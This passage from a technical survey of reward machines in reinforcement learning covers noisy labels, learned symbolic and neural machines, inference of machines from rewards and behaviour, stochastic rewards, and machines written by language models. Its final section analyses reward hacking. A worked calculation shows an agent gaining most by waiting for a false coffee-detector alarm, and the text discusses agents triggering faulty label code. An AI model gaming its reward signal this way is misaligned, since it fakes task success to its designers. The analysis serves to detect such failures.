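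When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM even outperformed the handmade machine. At every step, there was a small chance of falsely detecting both coffee and the office, so the agent's belief that it had succeeded gradually rose and could end the episode early. The learned machine slowed this rise. So the best machine for noisy labels can differ from the one that describes the task most directly.

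### Machines that read raw observations

Another way to avoid a handmade labelling function is to let the machine read the environment state directly. In the symbolic reward machines that Krug and Neider propose, each transition has a formula about the state, such as 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6. This formula describes a square area of the floor, and the machine makes the transition when the agent is inside it.

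A program can find the boxes from experience. The designer supplies only a template, "x is at least b₁ and less than b₂", with a similar condition for every other part of the state. A constraint solver, which searches for values that meet a list of conditions, then chooses the boundaries and transitions so that the machine reproduces all the rewards in its examples. To keep the machine deterministic, each transition requires its own template to be true and the other templates for that machine state to be false.

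In the grid office, the learned machine gave the same rewards as the true one on every run that could occur. In the continuous office, it was slightly wrong at the edges of the boxes. For one transition, the errors lay in strips at most about 0.002 wide in a room one unit wide, so an agent would rarely land there.

Their convergence proof requires that the templates can express the true conditions. Boxes suit positions and speeds, but "the camera shows a cup of coffee" does not correspond to a box of pixel values. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, use a neural network for this step. It reads an observation and outputs a probability for each of a fixed number of symbols. The machine's transitions are also probabilities, stored in one table Tⱼ for each symbol j. If pⱼ is the probability of symbol j and b is the current belief, written as a row of numbers,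 the new belief is

b′ = Σⱼ pⱼ (b Tⱼ).

Another table turns this belief into probabilities for the possible rewards. Because every step is a smooth calculation, training can adjust the network and both kinds of table together until they predict the rewards in recorded episodes. A setting called the temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the result behaves more like an ordinary machine.

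Dewidar and Umili tested this method on grids with several items, where the agent saw either its coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. Over five runs per task, agents using the method generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks. The advantage was largest when the agent also had to avoid certain items, probably because each violation brought an immediate penalty that helped the machine learn. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. However, Dewidar and Umili gave the method the true number of symbols, which a designer may not know.

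The learned symbols have no names, so a person checking the machine has to work out what each one stands for from the observations that produce it. The symbols may not match the items a person would name, even if the rewards are good, since two items with the same effect on reward could share a symbol.

### Learning the machine from labels and rewards

If the labels are reliable but nobody has written the machine, the agent can infer one from the rewards it receives. Xu and colleagues introduced a method called JIRP for this in 2020. It starts with a one-state machine and trains the agent with QRM until the environment gives a reward that the machine does not predict. It then saves that run as a counterexample, finds the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples, and resumes training.

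In the coffee task, this could happen as follows:

1. The first machine has one state and always gives 0.
2. The agent happens to deliver coffee. The labels {coffee}{office} earn 0 and then 1. A machine with one state can still explain this by giving 1 for every visit to the office.
3. This machine sends the agent straight to the office, where it receives 0. No machine with one state can give both 0 and 1 for the label {office}, so the method tries two states. Coffee must now lead to a new state, where the office earns 1.

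*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes a version of the search that uses a constraint solver. The solver has a yes-or-no variable for each possible transition, another for whether each recorded sequence of labels leads to each state, and a numeric variable for each reward. The constraints ensure that each state and label have exactly one next state and that the machine reproduces the recorded rewards. If no solution exists, the search adds a state and tries again. Each counterexample permanently rules out the current machine, and only finitely many structures are possible up to a given size, so the search eventually settles on a machine that gives the right rewards if the agent keeps exploring.

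The learned machine only has to be right about runs that can occur in the training environment. Suppose the office door stays locked until the agent has visited the coffee station. A machine that rewards entering the office then gives the correct reward on every run. Methods that prefer the smallest machine would choose it, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* points out. If a designer moved this machine to a building with an unlocked office, it would reward the agent for arriving without coffee. One remedy, which Hasanbeig and colleagues used in 2024, is to generate label sequences that the machine accepts but the environment cannot produce, and then learn a machine that rejects them. The designer has to choose their maximum length.

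In 2019, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues proposed a different method, which ignores reward values and searches for a machine that captures which labels can follow one another. This suits partially observable environments, where the agent needs memory to predict both what will happen and its reward.

### Learning the machine from unreliable labels

When labels are noisy, a machine that fits every run also fits the sensors' mistakes. Prob-IRM gives each example a penalty and looks for the machine that minimizes its length plus the penalties for the examples it doesn't fit. The method can therefore ignore rare examples that look like noise.

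However, the method may also ignore rare events that are real. Suppose the agent can succeed by visiting either A or B, and has done each once. The two runs share a total penalty of 10, so getting one wrong adds 5, while adding a transition to the machine adds 6. The method therefore gets a lower total by leaving out one of the two ways to succeed. If later runs mostly reach the missing location, the penalty for leaving it out rises, and the method switches to a machine that accepts only that location. It could keep switching forever, but each switch needs more new runs than the last, and the hundredth would need about 500 million.

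The total penalty controls this trade-off. In the coffee-and-mail task, totals of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably, so the main experiments used 3,200. The search for machines can also become slow when the sensors are imperfect. In the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, the search took 0.2% of the training time with perfect sensors. With sensors at 80% confidence, it took 27% on average and as much as 75%.

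### What an agent's behaviour reveals about its machine

Sometimes an observer can watch a skilled agent but not see its rewards or labels. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) study how much of the machine the observer can recover. They studied the case with known labels a year earlier.

The observer is assumed to know the environment's transition probabilities, a limit on the number of machine states, and the agent's action probabilities after every history up to some length. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, so it has exactly one optimal policy.

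If two histories end in the same cell but the agent's action probabilities differ, the machine must end in a different state after each. In the coffee task, an agent that turns towards the coffee station after one history and towards the office after another must remember a difference between them. Each such pair becomes a constraint, and a solver searches for a machine and a labelling function that satisfy all the constraints.

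But an agent may act the same way in two machine states, so some differences between machines never show in its behaviour. For example, the shaped and unshaped coffee rewards from the previous section produce the same optimal policy, even with the bonus for randomness, so an observer could not tell from that policy which rewards the agent received. An observer also cannot learn the names of states and labels from behaviour. In a patrol task, the solver found 36 solutions, which were all the same machine with three of its states and three of its labels renamed in 6 × 6 ways.

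Shehab and colleagues proved that histories of length |S| × m² are long enough to rule out any candidate machine that longer histories would rule out, where |S| is the number of environment states and m is the limit on machine states. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, they and the environment have at most |S| × m² combined states, so any longer history must visit some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves both machines in the same final states. If a long pair of histories rules out a candidate, a shorter pair must therefore rule it out too.

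For a grid with 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 16 × 16 = 256 steps. In the patrol task, histories of nine steps were enough, but they produced about 414 million pairs, which took up almost 25 GB. Shehab and colleagues reduced the number of pairs by starting with histories of six steps and then choosing longer pairs on which about half of the remaining candidates disagreed. If the agent behaved differently after the two histories in a pair, the observer could discard every candidate that put both histories in the same state.

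This method found the right machine in 29 of 30 trials by the time the histories had 13 steps. It needed about 292,000 pairs and half the computing time. When the observer chose pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates remained at 13 steps.

These results show what an observer could learn from perfect knowledge of an optimal policy. With real demonstrations, the observer would have to estimate the action probabilities from a limited number of runs. A chance difference between two estimates, or a mistake by the demonstrator, could look like evidence of an extra machine state.

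### Are noisy rewards a problem for the machine or for the learner?

A stochastic reward machine assigns each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed number. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* uses the example of a miner who sells gold or platinum at varying prices.

An ordinary reward machine cannot reproduce rewards that vary randomly, but it can give the agent the same objective, because the expected return is the discounted sum of the average rewards at each step. If gold sells for between 0.8 and 1.2, with an average of 1, a machine that always gives 1 for gold produces the same expected return for every policy. The variation still matters to a risk-averse agent. Fixed averages can also fail if today's price helps predict tomorrow's, because the agent could then benefit from remembering the price.

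Noisy rewards are a serious obstacle for a learner that has to infer the machine. If one sale of gold earns 0.95 and another earns 1.08 after the same labels, no machine with fixed rewards fits both runs. If the labels differ in some irrelevant way, the solver can fit both rewards by adding states, and it will keep adding them as new reward values appear.

The paper's method allows the recorded reward to differ from the machine's output by up to a known amount ε. When a run does not fit the machine, the method first tries to adjust the machine's outputs, and looks for a new structure only if that fails. It then improves its estimates of the averages using all the rewards so far.

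Suppose ε is 0.2 and the average prices are 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. While the agent has seen only prices between 0.9 and 1.2, a single output of 1.05 fits them all. Once it has seen gold sell for 0.85 and platinum for 1.28, no single output is within 0.2 of both, so the machine has to distinguish the metals. The agent may be unable to detect some differences however much data it collects. If one reward varies evenly between 0 and 1 and another between 0.1 and 0.2, an output of 0.5 with ε = 0.5 fits both, although their averages are 0.5 and 0.15. The convergence proof assumes that such cases don't occur.

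In ten runs on the mining task, this method learned an optimal policy, while JIRP tried larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. Replaying each unexpected run 20 times and averaging the rewards also worked, but more slowly. In a farming task where runs rarely repeated exactly, the averaging method stalled waiting for just five samples of the same run. Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks.

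### Machines written by language models

A designer can also describe the task in words and let a language model write the machine. In *ARM-FM*, one model writes the states and transitions, Python code for the labels, and a description of each state. Another model criticises the result, and the two repeat this for several rounds. A person can approve the output or ask for corrections, but the method also works without human review.

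For the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the machines. Agents trained with them solved three long tasks involving keys, doors and obstacles. A plain deep Q-network, an agent with a curiosity bonus and a language model acting directly all failed at these tasks. In a Minecraft-like world, the machine's rewards for finding wood, stone and iron helped an agent learn to mine a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. The generated machines were good enough to teach the tasks, but a machine that teaches a task can still contain mistakes about events that rarely occur.

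In a separate test of machine quality, open-weight models of different sizes wrote machines, label code and descriptions for 1,000 tasks in a grid world, and another language model judged whether they were correct. Larger models made fewer mistakes, and Qwen3-32B was among the most reliable. Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than at writing label code. A correct machine can still receive wrong labels from faulty code, so a designer has to check both. The scores also depend on the judge, which can make mistakes and may overlook the same errors as the models it is judging.

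### Optimising the wrong reward

Some mistakes in a reward machine are easy to find because its structure is visible. For example, a designer may want to check that the agent never earns a reward without first getting coffee. A program can follow every transition from the start state, using one extra bit to record whether the coffee event has occurred. The reward machine for the coffee task has three states, so there are at most 3 × 2 = 6 combinations of state and bit to check.

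If someone had accidentally written "coffee or mail" in the first row of the table, the program would find the sequence {mail}{office}, which earns a reward of 1 without any coffee. Without this check, the agent would exploit the mistake whenever the mail was closer than the coffee. CRM and shaping would not correct the mistake, since they help the agent learn whatever task the machine describes.

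However, this check only compares labels with one another. It cannot establish that the label {coffee} means there is coffee. Consider the 5% detector again, but suppose that the reward now depends on the detector too. The agent is in the cell next to the office, and the coffee station is ten steps away. With γ = 0.9, it can do one of the following:

| Behaviour | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Fetch real coffee and ignore false alarms on the way | 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 |
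| Set off for the coffee, but turn back at the first false alarm | 0.24 |
| Wait by the office for a false alarm, then step in | 0.045 / (1 − 0.855) ≈ 0.31 |

The best policy is to wait by the door. The machine's table is correct, its reward is Markov on the product state, and Q-learning will find this policy if it explores enough. If a poster of a coffee cup hung near the office and always triggered the detector, it would be an even better target. This example is a calculation, not a recorded incident, but it follows from how the agent learns, which is by maximising a reward that depends on the detector's output, whether or not there is any coffee.

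A faulty sensor can still mislead an agent that keeps a belief. Prob-IRM rewards its agent for the rise in its belief in success, minus the rise in its belief in failure. If repeated reports from one place inflate the belief in success, an agent could earn reward by standing there. The method can detect the error by comparing its final belief with the true outcome of each episode, but it responds by learning a new machine, which does not fix the sensor.

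An agent may learn to trigger faulty label code instead of completing the task. To detect this, a designer needs evidence that does not come from the label code. In *ARM-FM*'s experiments, the environment also gave its own reward for completing the task. An agent that had learned only to trigger faulty labels would collect the machine's rewards while the environment's reward stayed near zero.
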